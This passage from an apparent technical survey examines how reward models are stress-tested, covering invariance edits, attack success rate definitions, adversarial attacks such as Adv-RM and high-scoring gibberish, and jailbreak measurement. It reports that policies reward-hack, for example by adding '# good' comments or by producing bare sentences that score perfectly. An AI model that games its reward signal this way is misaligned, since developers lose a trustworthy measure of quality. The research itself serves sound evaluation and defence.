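| Qwen3-14B | Correct verdict and sound reason | 76.3% | 54.0% | 61.7 |

At both sizes, fidelity rose much more than accuracy, and the policy's average rose by about two points. This suggests the quality of the reasons matters in its own right, although training for sound reasons may have improved the verdicts in ways the accuracy test missed.

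The fidelity score also depends heavily on one language model, Gemini 3 Pro. For RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, Gemini saw which response was labeled better and wrote an explanation to fit. For HelpSteer3, it combined several human reviewers' comments. Gemini then judged whether each reward model's reasons matched these references. Its own judgments had by far the fewest unsound reasons on all three test sets, between 1.6% and 5.6%, as one would expect when a model is compared with explanations it wrote itself.

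The researchers compared Gemini's decisions with human ones on 53 HelpSteer3 judgments, all written by Qwen3-14B. The F1 score, which combines the share of Gemini's positive decisions that people agreed with and the share of people's positive decisions that Gemini matched, was 0.90. Agreement was good, but the sample was small and included none of the explanations that Gemini generated from a label alone. Where Gemini did that, a reward model could lose points for giving a valid reason that Gemini's explanation omits.

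A sound explanation doesn't prove that the reward model reached its verdict for the reasons given. A bulleted list in the response may have determined the verdict, even if the explanation cites the response's sympathy. Testing for this requires changing the response, for example by removing the list, and checking whether the verdict changes.

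## How much do scores change when a response is edited but its quality is not?

Editing a response and scoring it again shows which features affect the reward model's score. In an invariance test, researchers make an edit that leaves the quality unchanged, such as turning a bulleted list into a paragraph, and the score should barely change. In a sensitivity test, they damage the response, for example by replacing a correct date with a wrong one, and the score should fall.

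A reward model should be tested on both harmless and damaging edits, because it can do well on one kind while failing on the other. If it gives every response the same score, harmless edits won't change its scores, but it can't distinguish good responses from bad ones. A model that lowers the score whenever any word changes will detect every damaging edit but also penalize every harmless one.

### Measuring the change

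Suppose researchers reword both responses in five pairs without changing their quality. The table gives invented scores for each pair, with the chosen response's score first and the rejected response's second.

| Pair | Before | After | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 1.6 / 0.2 | Right | Right |
| 2 | 1.0 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.7 | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | 1.5 / −0.5 | 1.3 / −0.3 | Right | Right |
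| 4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.5 / 0.3 | Wrong | Right |
| 5 | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.3 / 0.6 | Right | Wrong |

Four measures summarize the damage.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of accuracy | 80% − 60% | 20 points |
| Reversal rate | 2 of the 4 pairs first ranked correctly | 50% |
| Normalized score change | average change, ignoring sign / ordinary spread = 0.33 / 0.8 | 0.41 |
| Effect size | average loss of confidence / standard deviation of the losses = 0.079 / 0.147 | 0.54 |

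The drop in accuracy understates how many mistakes the edits introduced, because the lucky correction in pair 4 cancels one of the two new mistakes. The reversal rate avoids this by counting only pairs that the reward model ranked correctly before the edit. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) defines an unstable preference the same way.

The ordinary spread is the standard deviation of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's different responses to one prompt, assumed here to be 0.8. Dividing score changes by this spread makes them comparable across reward models with different scales. If the spread were 3.0 instead and scores were normally distributed, an edit that adds 0.6 points would move a median response to about the 58th percentile. If the spread were 0.5, the same edit would move it to about the 88th, making it much more likely to be chosen in best-of-n sampling.

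*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect size as the mean loss of confidence divided by the standard deviation of the losses, where confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen response is better. Because the divisor is the spread of the losses rather than the ordinary spread of confidence, the effect size partly measures consistency. A mean loss of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.005 gives an effect size of 2.0, while a mean loss of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.30 gives only 0.33.

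To test whether the effect could be due to chance, Zang and colleagues randomly flip the signs of the losses many times and count how often the result is at least as large as the real one. For the five pairs above, 5 of the 32 possible sign patterns give a result at least that large, so the p-value is 0.16. Five pairs are too few to show that the rewording had a systematic effect.

Only the normalized score change detects an edit that shifts both responses' scores equally. If headings add two points to every response, adding them to both responses in a pair doesn't change the order or the confidence, but a policy could still gain two points by learning to write headings.

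### Twenty-eight edits in reWordBench

Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, edited RewardBench items in 28 ways and tested ten of the benchmark's top reward models. Seven of these give scores, and three are generative models that pick one of two responses. The edits fall into three types:

- nine controlled edits, which follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or a meaningless web address, or writing the prompt in a simple cipher;
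- ten naturalistic edits, such as paraphrases, typos, and translation into Spanish and back;
- nine edits aimed at coding, mathematics or safety.

The table gives accuracy before and after some of the edits for three of the reward models. The first two output scores and the third is generative.

| Edit | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | internlm2-20b-reward | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
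| Extra spaces around punctuation | 92 → 91 | 89 → 89 | 93 → 92 |
| Prompt in a cipher (each letter moved 13 places) | 91 → 66 | 92 → 68 | 95 → 86 |
| Typos with neighbouring keys | 91 → 87 | 88 → 82 | 92 → 90 |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 88 → 80 | 92 → 82 |
| Look-alike letters from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 88 → 53 | 92 → 59 |
| Swapped answer formats in mathematics | 95 → 73 | 94 → 95 | 97 → 83 |
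| "# bad" after each line of correct code, "# good" after each line of faulty code | 93 → 22 | 96 → 56 | 99 → 42 |

The mathematics edit exposes a flaw in RewardBench. Its correct mathematics solutions all put the final answer in a box, while the incorrect ones all put it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, the first model's accuracy fell by 22 points, while the second model's did not fall. Part of the first model's original accuracy therefore came from recognising the box.

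The scoring model with the highest original accuracy, out of seven, was no longer the most accurate after 18 of the 28 edits. Another model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, went from 70% to 91% accuracy on Python code when every line of both responses ended in "# bad". It looks perfectly robust if robustness is measured by loss of accuracy, but the irrelevant comment changed which response it scored higher in at least a fifth of the pairs.

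Some of these failures matter more for optimization than others. A policy could easily learn to write "# good" after each line of code, but it can't exploit a weakness to enciphered prompts, because it writes only the response. A reward model may also fail the cipher test simply because it can't decode the text. Even when a policy can't exploit it, sensitivity to the wording of prompts makes the reward unreliable. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that rewording an instruction can reverse a reward model's judgment of whether a robot succeeded. Reward models built for robotics were more stable than many larger general-purpose models.

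Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models with ten edits and found that edits to responses generally did more damage than edits to prompts. Substituting synonyms and translating into another language did the most damage. For Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, translation had an effect size of 0.74, while expanding the responses had an effect size of −0.20, where the negative sign means that confidence rose. The edits affected the reward models much less on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

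### Did a more stable reward model select better responses?

Wu and colleagues also trained two reward models on the same conversations. They trained one in the ordinary way and trained the other, the regularized model, to also give each response and its paraphrase similar scores. The table shows both models' accuracy on the original RewardBench items and on the edited ones.

| Section | Ordinary, original → edited | Regularized, original → edited |
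|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3 | 90.5 → 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1 | 66.4 → 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3 | 78.9 → 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9 | 84.9 → 69.1 |

The regularized model was less accurate on every section of the original benchmark, but it lost less accuracy when the items changed. Wu and colleagues then used each model for best-of-64 sampling and fine-tuned a policy on the responses each had selected. A language model judge preferred the regularized model's results in every setting, with a win rate of up to 59%. In this comparison, stability was a better guide than ordinary accuracy to which reward model would produce better results.

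This is only one comparison, though. To rule out a preference for longer answers, Wu and colleagues repeated the judging on pairs of nearly equal length. The win rates were 58% and 57% for best-of-64 on two sets of prompts, and 52% for the fine-tuned policy. Each win rate is based on 100 to 250 pairs, so its standard error is three to five points and the 52% could easily be a tie. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also written the paraphrases used in training. Regularization may have improved the scores in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stability.

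### Style and substance in RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* tests both whether scores stay the same when an edit leaves quality unchanged and whether they change when an edit affects quality. In its opening example, the reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gives a correct explanation of Schrödinger's cat 4.48 points. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the explanation wrong but lowers its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics then raises the wrong explanation's score to 4.66.

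The benchmark has 1,327 prompts, each with correct and incorrect responses in three styles, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the "normal" comparisons, both responses have the same style. In the "easy" ones the correct response is more elaborate, and in the "hard" ones the incorrect response is more elaborate. Accuracy on normal comparisons measures sensitivity to errors, while the gap between easy and hard accuracy measures the influence of style.

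| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 24.9 | 69.5 |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 | 56.2 | 64.9 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | −11.9 | 64.8 |

The last two models, BTRM and SOLAR, have almost the same average but opposite biases. BTRM strongly favours elaborate answers, and SOLAR mildly favours plain ones. A policy trained on either could drift in a direction that the average doesn't reveal.

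The hard comparisons don't penalize a legitimate preference for fuller answers, because a correct short answer should beat an incorrect long one.

The evidence that RM-Bench scores predict policy quality is weak. RM-Bench compared the scores of four reward models with the performance of policies trained on them with PPO, and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07), against 0.21 for RewardBench. The p-values fit a sample of twelve, which would be four reward models in three task areas, and those data points would not be independent. The comparison also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code.

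Kim and colleagues found a negative correlation between RM-Bench safety scores and best-of-16 results, but they used only 200 prompts, half of them harmful, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether each selected response refused or complied. With nine reward models and an imperfect judge, the result can't establish that a high score is harmful, but it gives developers no reason to choose a reward model by its RM-Bench safety score. On mathematics, comparing only responses of the same style lowered r² with γ from 0.41 to 0.34.

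### Edits to step-by-step solutions

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of test to two process reward models. They made eight kinds of edit to mathematics problems and solutions. Each solution as a whole is scored from 0 to 1, and the table shows the average change in that score.

| Edit | Should the score fall? | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
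|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the steps shorter | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | No | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unfounded assumption | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

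Both models passed the invariance tests easily, but each failed to penalize some kinds of edits that made a response worse. Some edits swapped in the solution to a different problem. In one example, a question about the length of a red rope is paired with a calculation of how far Jeff walks to work. Tiwari and colleagues report that the Qwen model's score usually stayed high after such swaps, while the Skywork model's score typically fell by about 0.8.

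The averages in the table don't fit that description of the Skywork model. With a mean change of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, at most 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more, so it is unclear how well it detects a swapped question. The finding about the Qwen model has some independent support, since its score hardly fell when the question was missing. Its developers trained it to find the first wrong step, and every step of a sound solution to another problem may look correct. It did detect the contradiction when only the numbers in the question changed.

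### Checking that an edit is harmless

An invariance test works only if its edits leave the response's quality unchanged. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* requires that people prefer the same response before and after the edit, but checking this directly means collecting new human judgments. In one of the paper's examples, a warning is added to the correct answer that it may be harmful or misleading, and the incorrect answer is described as helpful and safe. A person who believed these notes might reasonably change their preference, so the requirement needs checking.

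Automatic checks take less work but miss some changes of meaning. For back-translation, speech conversion and word deletion, Wu and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.7 between numerical representations of the original and edited texts. Deleting the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning yet leave this similarity high. The researchers checked a few edits by hand and acknowledge that the paraphrases are not strictly guaranteed to be equivalent to the originals.

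Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o check every edit, then reviewed by hand those that changed the score by more than 0.5. Choosing edits for review by the size of the score change can bias the results. In an invariance test, the review removes bad edits only where the score changed a lot, which makes the reward model look more stable. In a sensitivity test, an edit that was meant to damage the response but did no real harm can go unreviewed because the score changed little, and then be counted as an error the model missed. Reviewing a random sample as well would show how common these mistakes are.

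Language models also tend to change more than they are asked to. In an example from *RATE* (2024), a reward model gives a score of −7.6 to a text that starts with a vowel and contains typos. A language model rewrites the text so that it no longer starts with a vowel, and the score rises to −5.6. The rewrite also corrected the typos, so the increase can't be attributed to the vowel alone. When the language model rewrites the text again to restore the initial vowel, the score stays at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites removes most of the side effects, because both have been through the language model. *RATE* reports that this correction substantially changed the estimates for a variety of reward models and features.

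### Does stability predict better policies?

Reward models that ignore harmless edits plausibly produce better policies, but no experiment has yet shown this across a wide range of reward models. Zang and colleagues come closest. They chose five reward models with low effect sizes and five with high ones, and used PPO to train two policies on each, one in the ordinary way and the other with edited prompts and instructions to write in the altered styles. When GPT-5 compared the two policies, the second tended to win less often for reward models with larger effect sizes (Spearman correlation −0.881).

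This shows that unstable reward models are less robust to altered training conditions. But the experiment doesn't show whether the stable reward models produced better policies than the unstable ones, because each comparison was between two policies trained on the same reward model. A reward model that produced two equally bad policies would still score 50%. Choosing reward models from the two extremes also tends to raise the correlation.

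Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, trained a reward model to score a response above a deliberately damaged version of it, and to treat two responses as tied when neither had anything to do with the question. The model was more robust on reWordBench and selected better responses in best-of-n sampling at every n they report. Its accuracy on RewardBench also rose by up to 5.4%, so the better selections may be due as much to accuracy as to robustness.

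A reward model can pass invariance tests and still fail under optimization. The Qwen process reward model passed all four tests, but when Tiwari and colleagues trained a small policy against it on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the reward reached 1.0 and the share of correct answers fell to zero.

They also trained a policy against the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork process reward model. Training raised the policy's average score on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641. When they rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics, the score fell to 0.472, so 43% of the gain had come from wording. Rephrasing ordinary solutions had lowered the larger Skywork model's score by only 0.02. Model size may explain part of the difference, but training also pushes a policy toward the particular wordings that a reward model overrates. Developers should therefore repeat the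 invariance test on the trained policy's own responses.

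## How should the success rate of a deliberate attack be defined?

In a deliberate attack, researchers search for responses that one particular reward model overrates, whereas an invariance test applies the same edits for every reward model. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce a response the reward model scores highly but the gold signal rates as bad. The same attack on the same reward model can have a success rate of 3% or 95%, depending on how the researchers define a high score, a bad response and an attempt.

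A test that doesn't search for a reward model's faults can understate its vulnerability to attack. *HARVE* (2026) tests whether reward models prefer good responses to "hacked" ones prepared in advance. Eight public models did so in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. The hacked responses weren't tailored to these models, so a search aimed at one of them would probably find more faults.

### Five choices

A definition of success has to fix five things:

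- the threshold T(x) above which a proxy score on prompt x counts as high;
- the gold signal g, and the threshold B(x) below which a response counts as bad;
- the denominator, which can be the number of attempts or the number of prompts;
- the search budget, such as K attempts per prompt;
- the set A of allowed responses, such as fluent text of up to 500 words.

An attempt y on prompt x succeeds if

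r(x, y) > T(x), g(x, y) < B(x), and y is in A

and the success rate per prompt is

ASR(K) = (prompts with at least one success in the first K attempts) / (all prompts tested)

Suppose an attack makes five attempts on each of 20 prompts, 100 in all. The percentiles in the table refer to ordinary responses to the same prompt.

| Proxy score | Gold score | Allowed text | Denominator | Success rate |
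|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | Any | Any | 100 attempts | 60% |
| Above the median | Below the median | Any | 100 attempts | 48% |
| Above the median | Below the median | Any | 20 prompts, five attempts each | 95% |
| Top 5% | Bottom 5% | Any | 100 attempts | 12% |
| Top 5% | Bottom 5% | Any | 20 prompts, five attempts each | 40% |
| Top 5% | Bottom 5% | Any | 20 prompts, first attempt only | 10% |
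| Top 5% | Bottom 5% | Fluent only | 100 attempts | 3% |
| Top 5% | Bottom 5% | Any | 24 attempts with a top-5% proxy score | 50% |

The first row also counts good responses that deserve their high scores, so it isn't a true attack success rate. The last row gives the chance that a very high-scoring attempt is bad, regardless of how often the attack reaches such scores.

If each of K attempts on a prompt has the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^K. This formula can mislead because real prompts differ in difficulty. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) generated eight responses to each of 100 prompts, and in one setting 743 of the 800 responses (92.9%) succeeded. The formula would predict at least one success on nearly every prompt, but six prompts had none, and they account for 48 of the 57 failures.

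### Thresholds based on ordinary responses

Because reward scores have no fixed zero or unit, researchers need to set the thresholds relative to other responses. They can sample a few hundred ordinary responses to each prompt and use percentiles of those scores as the thresholds. They should also report which policy wrote the responses, because a weak policy leads to lower thresholds.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) uses two definitions of a successful attack. Under the standard definition, an attack succeeds if the reward model and the gold signal rank a pair of responses in opposite orders. Under the strict one, the reward model must score a response above its average for ordinary responses, and the gold signal must score the same response more than 1.96 standard deviations below its own average. The paper describes this gold cutoff as the bottom 5%,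 but for a normal distribution it is the bottom 2.5%. An existing attack that replaces words with synonyms succeeded on 18.8% of test prompts by the standard definition and on none by the strict one.

With loose thresholds, ordinary mistakes also count as successful attacks. Under the independent-noise model, if a reward model has 80% accuracy, 10% of ordinary responses have a proxy score above the median and a gold score below it. With 32 draws per prompt, 97% of prompts would have at least one such response without any attack. If success requires a proxy score in the top 5% and a gold score in the bottom 5%, the chance that an ordinary draw qualifies is below one in ten million.

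### The error rate without an attack

Researchers can correct for such mistakes by sampling ordinary responses with the same budget and subtracting their success rate:

excess success rate = ASR(K) with the attack − ASR(K) with ordinary sampling

Both terms need the same K. Research on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model comply with harmful requests, shows why. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that reported success rates of 89% for a jailbreak given 392 tries per request and 31% for another given one try. With 392 tries, a method that works on 1% of tries would succeed at least once on 98% of requests.

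Chouldechova and colleagues also sent each of 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a setting that makes its answers highly varied. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. In another study, which used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% with about as many tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. Repeating the unaltered requests therefore worked better than most of the jailbreaks.

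Another option is to test only prompts that the reward model gets right before the attack. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) removed every prompt on which any of its reward models already preferred a rejected response. Every model therefore starts with an error rate of zero, but the results describe only the easier prompts. Adding a weaker reward model to the comparison would also change which prompts remain.

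### Mistakes by the judge

The gold signal makes mistakes too. Suppose a judge recognizes a share h of the bad responses and wrongly condemns a share f of the acceptable ones. If the true success rate of single attempts is s, the measured rate will average

measured rate = h × s + f × (1 − s)

and solving for s gives the corrected rate, (measured rate − f) / (h − f). In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems both truly succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. Researchers therefore need to check h and f separately for each reward model and each attack.

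False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses, an attack that never works will appear to succeed on 64% of prompts after 50 independent tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a case in which the jailbreak with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found an extreme case of the success rate depending on how success is defined. Translating harmful requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

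### Success as a function of the search budget

Measuring the success rate at a single attack budget can make a reward model look safer than it is. Tamber and colleagues attacked two versions of a search engine's scoring model, one of which they had trained to resist such attacks. With a budget of up to 8,192 candidate texts per attack, the success rate was 72% for the ordinary version and 9% for the hardened one. With 16 times as many candidates, the rates were 99.7% and 78%. Plotting the success rate against the number of candidates would show how many more candidates an attacker needs to succeed as often against the hardened version.

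The budget can also reverse a comparison between attacks. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, a method that rewrites requests beat a method based on fictional stories by 32 percentage points. When both methods had at most five answers per request, rewriting trailed by 50 points. The smaller budget may not explain the whole change, because the researchers also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting method could run.

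The number of attempts at test time often leaves out most of the computation behind an attack. Bukharin and colleagues make four attempts per prompt, but first use about 192 hours of A100 GPU time to train a language model to write the attacks. Comparisons between attacks are fairer when they count how many responses the reward model scores and the total computing time, including training.

### Fluent and meaningless text

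Fluent responses and meaningless ones need separate success rates because they pose different risks. A policy that starts from ordinary language can drift towards fluent responses that the reward model overrates, but it is much less likely to produce a particular string of gibberish.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, report three measures for their attack: whether the response is still as good or bad as intended, how readable it is, and how often the reward model misjudges it. They estimate readability from how predictable the text is to GPT-2, an older language model. Repetitive nonsense can also be predictable, so people still need to read a sample. Their attack searches for both good responses with low scores and bad responses with high scores. Only the second kind counts as a successful attack here, because a policy gains nothing by writing low-scoring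 responses.

### Four definitions of success

Studies of attacks on reward models have made all five choices differently.

| | Bukharin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Tiwari and colleagues | Tamber and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High score | Above an ordinary response, or above the average | Above GPT-5's answer | No threshold; average score reported | Above the chosen response |
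| Bad response | Judged worse than an ordinary one, or far below average | Assumed, because the text is scrambled | Solution already known to be flawed | Edited version of a rejected response |
| Denominator | Prompts | Responses | None | Rejected responses |
| Budget | Four attempts, after training an attacker | Eight attempts, after training an attacker | 1,000 optimization steps | Up to 131,072 candidates |
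| Allowed text | Anything the attacker writes | Scrambled text | A flawed solution plus up to 100 tokens | Edits to the rejected response |

### Disagreement between reward models

Adv-RM, a method from Bukharin and colleagues, trains a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores above average but a second reward model scores very low. The second model's scores guide the search, and a separate gold signal determines whether the attack succeeded.

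In a test with artificial preferences, the correlation between two reward models' disagreement and the gold score was only −0.05 for ordinary responses, but −0.70 for responses written by the attacker. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of a bad response only when it is strong. The method can't find faults that both reward models share.

In this artificial setting, Adv-RM succeeded on all 128 test prompts, even by the strict definition. Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading public reward models and measured success by the standard definition, using three judges. The last column gives the human verdict on an ordinary policy trained against the same reward model for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

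| Reward model | Adv-RM, judged by people | Adv-RM, judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Adv-RM, judged by Llama 405B | Ordinary training, judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | 18% |

The 70B Nemotron model looks far more robust than the 340B one when Llama is the judge, but about equally robust when humans are. One reason for the low attack success rate under the Llama judge may be that a language model judge had to prefer the same response in both orders of presentation, so inconsistent verdicts counted as failed attacks. Bukharin and colleagues also suggest that the attacks fool the judges themselves.

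The human judges rated about 50 pairs per method. The published standard error for the 100% result is zero, but 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 94%.

The three reward models had different weaknesses. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to responses with nonsense in the middle, and the third to responses without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model had only weak effects on the others, and attacks on one Nemotron model did not work on the other Nemotron model. Attacks developed against one reward model are therefore a poor test of another.

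### Meaningless text with high scores

Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to raise a reward model's score. They scrambled the language model's output before scoring, so the reward model received only gibberish. The main reward model they attacked, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, ranks first on RewardBench 2.

An attempt succeeded if the gibberish outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Two versions of the attack succeeded in 97.6% and 100% of responses, with average scores of 33.6 and 43.8 against 17.5 for GPT-5. Before training, the second version succeeded in 1.1%. Against a similar reward model based on Qwen, the two versions succeeded in 97.9% and 92.9% of responses. Random tokens succeeded in 0% and 1% of cases, so these reward models don't simply favour unfamiliar text.

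The definition needs no gold judge as long as every output is gibberish, which readers could confirm on a sample. The length limit also matters. In one version, the responses averaged about 7 points when cut to 1,792 tokens but more than 30 at the full 2,048, so a test with a slightly lower limit would have missed most of the problem.

### Tokens added to flawed solutions

Tiwari and colleagues searched for token sequences that raise a process reward model's score when added to flawed mathematics solutions. The search uses the reward model's internal calculations, which an ordinary policy doesn't have access to. They optimized each sequence on eight solutions and tested it on eight solutions to problems from the following year's AIME competition.

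| Process reward model | Average score on new solutions | With 100 added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.287 | 0.245 |

The sequence transferred well for the smallest model and hardly at all for the other two. These averages don't determine a success rate. If a score above 0.5 counts as high, at least seven of the eight solutions must have scored high for the smallest model. For the larger Skywork model, the number could be anything from zero to six.

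Eight solutions are also too few for small differences to mean much. The Qwen model's average score before the attack was 0.658 on the first set of eight and 0.287 on the second. On the first set, the search lowered the average to 0.437. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this drop to how the model's score depends on the weakest step of a solution. But the search itself may have been poor, since adding nothing would have left the score higher.

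### Edits to rejected responses

Tamber and colleagues edited three rejected responses to each of 100 RewardBench 2 prompts until they outscored the chosen response. They compared an ordinary reward model with 3 billion parameters with one trained to resist several kinds of attack. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of editing steps in brackets.

| Type of edit | Ordinary reward model | Hardened reward model |
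|---|---|---|
| Random changes to characters and words | 93.3% (98) | 62.7% (276) |
| Token swaps guided by the model's gradients | 95.3% (94) | 64.7% (272) |
| Plausible word replacements | 99.3% (49) | 97.0% (83) |

The plausible replacements produced the most readable text and had the highest success rate, which the hardening barely reduced. An average over the three types would hide this. More readable edits are also more likely to improve a rejected response by accident, in which case the definition would count a deserved high score as a successful attack.

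The average step counts count each failure as 512 steps, the maximum allowed, so a higher maximum would raise them. Among successful random edits alone, the average works out to about 68 steps for the ordinary model and 136 for the hardened one.

Better or larger reward models weren't consistently harder to attack. Among three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, random edits succeeded 86% of the time against the 1-billion-parameter model, 57% against the 3-billion and 84% against the 8-billion.

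### Do attack rates predict what ordinary training finds?

Attacks find far more faults than ordinary training does. In Bukharin and colleagues' artificial setting, responses from an overtrained ordinary policy met the strict definition on 1.3% of test prompts, compared with 100% for Adv-RM. The ordinary policy's responses were often good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. For the three public reward models, the success rate under ordinary training was 18% to 24% according to human judges, with standard errors of about five or six points. The Skywork model was the easiest to attack but was no worse than the others under ordinary training.

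A KL penalty makes meaningless text an especially unlikely result. Suppose the starting policy gives each token of a 2,048-token string of gibberish a probability of about 1 in 150. A policy that always wrote that string would have a KL divergence of about 10,000 nats from the starting policy. On the scale of Zhang and colleagues' Llama-based target, the gain over GPT-5's answers is about 26 points, which would exceed the penalty only if β were below about 0.0026. Even without a penalty, the policy would still have to find the string.

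Resisting an attack doesn't guarantee safety in training either. The Qwen process reward model withstood Tiwari and colleagues' token search but failed in training, where the policy learned to write only an opening sentence with no mathematics. The token search could not have produced this output because it could only add text to an existing solution.

Hardening experiments are more encouraging. Bukharin and colleagues added Adv-RM's responses to the training data as rejected examples. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked, and policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps. The reward model's RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0, so the difference would have been hard to detect from accuracy alone. But adding more than about 1,000 attack examples made the final policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike.

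Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against one ordinary and two hardened reward models, then had a language model judge compare the resulting policies on 1,774 prompts. When the KL penalty in training was 0.02, the policy from the moderately hardened model won 46.1% of comparisons and the one from the ordinary model won 39.9%. The policy from the strongly hardened model did about as well as the one from the moderately hardened model, although the strongly hardened model's average accuracy on two benchmarks was almost the same as the ordinary model's (67.1% against 66.9%). This suggests that resistance to attack has some value beyond accuracy. However, they measured attack success on 3-billion-parameter reward models, while these comparisons used 8-billion-parameter ones.

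In both studies, hardening may have improved the reward models in ways unrelated to the attacks. Neither study measured attack success for a wide range of independently trained reward models and compared the rates with the policies each model produced. Until someone does, developers can at least check during training whether the policy has begun to write responses similar to those an attack finds.

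## What do tasks with checkable answers add?

Stress tests need a gold signal, but human votes are expensive and a gold reward model may have the same faults as the proxy. On verifiable tasks such as mathematics or coding, a program can provide the gold signal by comparing the final answer with a known one or running the code against tests. The program can score every sampled response at almost no cost, and a response's length or polish doesn't affect its score.

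Researchers can reuse the marks for any number of reward models. The gold score is also easy to interpret because it is the percentage of right answers, and it has a known upper limit, which is the share of prompts for which the sample contains at least one right answer.

### How to build a testbed

The benchmark from Frick and colleagues, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has one part based on human votes and another based on correctness. They built the second part as follows:

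1. Choose five existing benchmarks with automatic checkers: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (following precise instructions).
2. Draw up to 500 prompts from each benchmark and have a language model answer each prompt 32 times. Repeat this with four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma-2-9b-it and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.
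3. Mark every response with the benchmark's checker.
4. Discard prompts that the model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, with some exceptions. This leaves prompts with 4 to 28 right answers out of 32.
5. Keep up to 128 prompts for each combination of model and benchmark.

This produced 2,555 prompts and 81,760 marked responses. All 32 responses to a prompt come from the same language model, so a reward model can't do well just by recognizing the style of a stronger model.

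Frick and colleagues removed the hardest prompts partly because the few right answers to them may be lucky guesses. The filter also makes the testbed specific to the policies that wrote the responses. A much stronger policy would answer most of these prompts correctly every time, so testing a reward model on that policy's responses would require harder prompts.

Some models answered each coding prompt with almost the same program every time. Frick and colleagues therefore asked for comments explaining each part of the code, which made the responses longer and more varied. Some tasks were also ambiguous, so they showed the models a few test cases and kept a larger set for marking.

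### What the curves show

The table shows how often each of seven scorers ranked the right response above the wrong one in a pair, and the highest point on each scorer's best-of-k curve. The last row is a baseline that always prefers the longer response.

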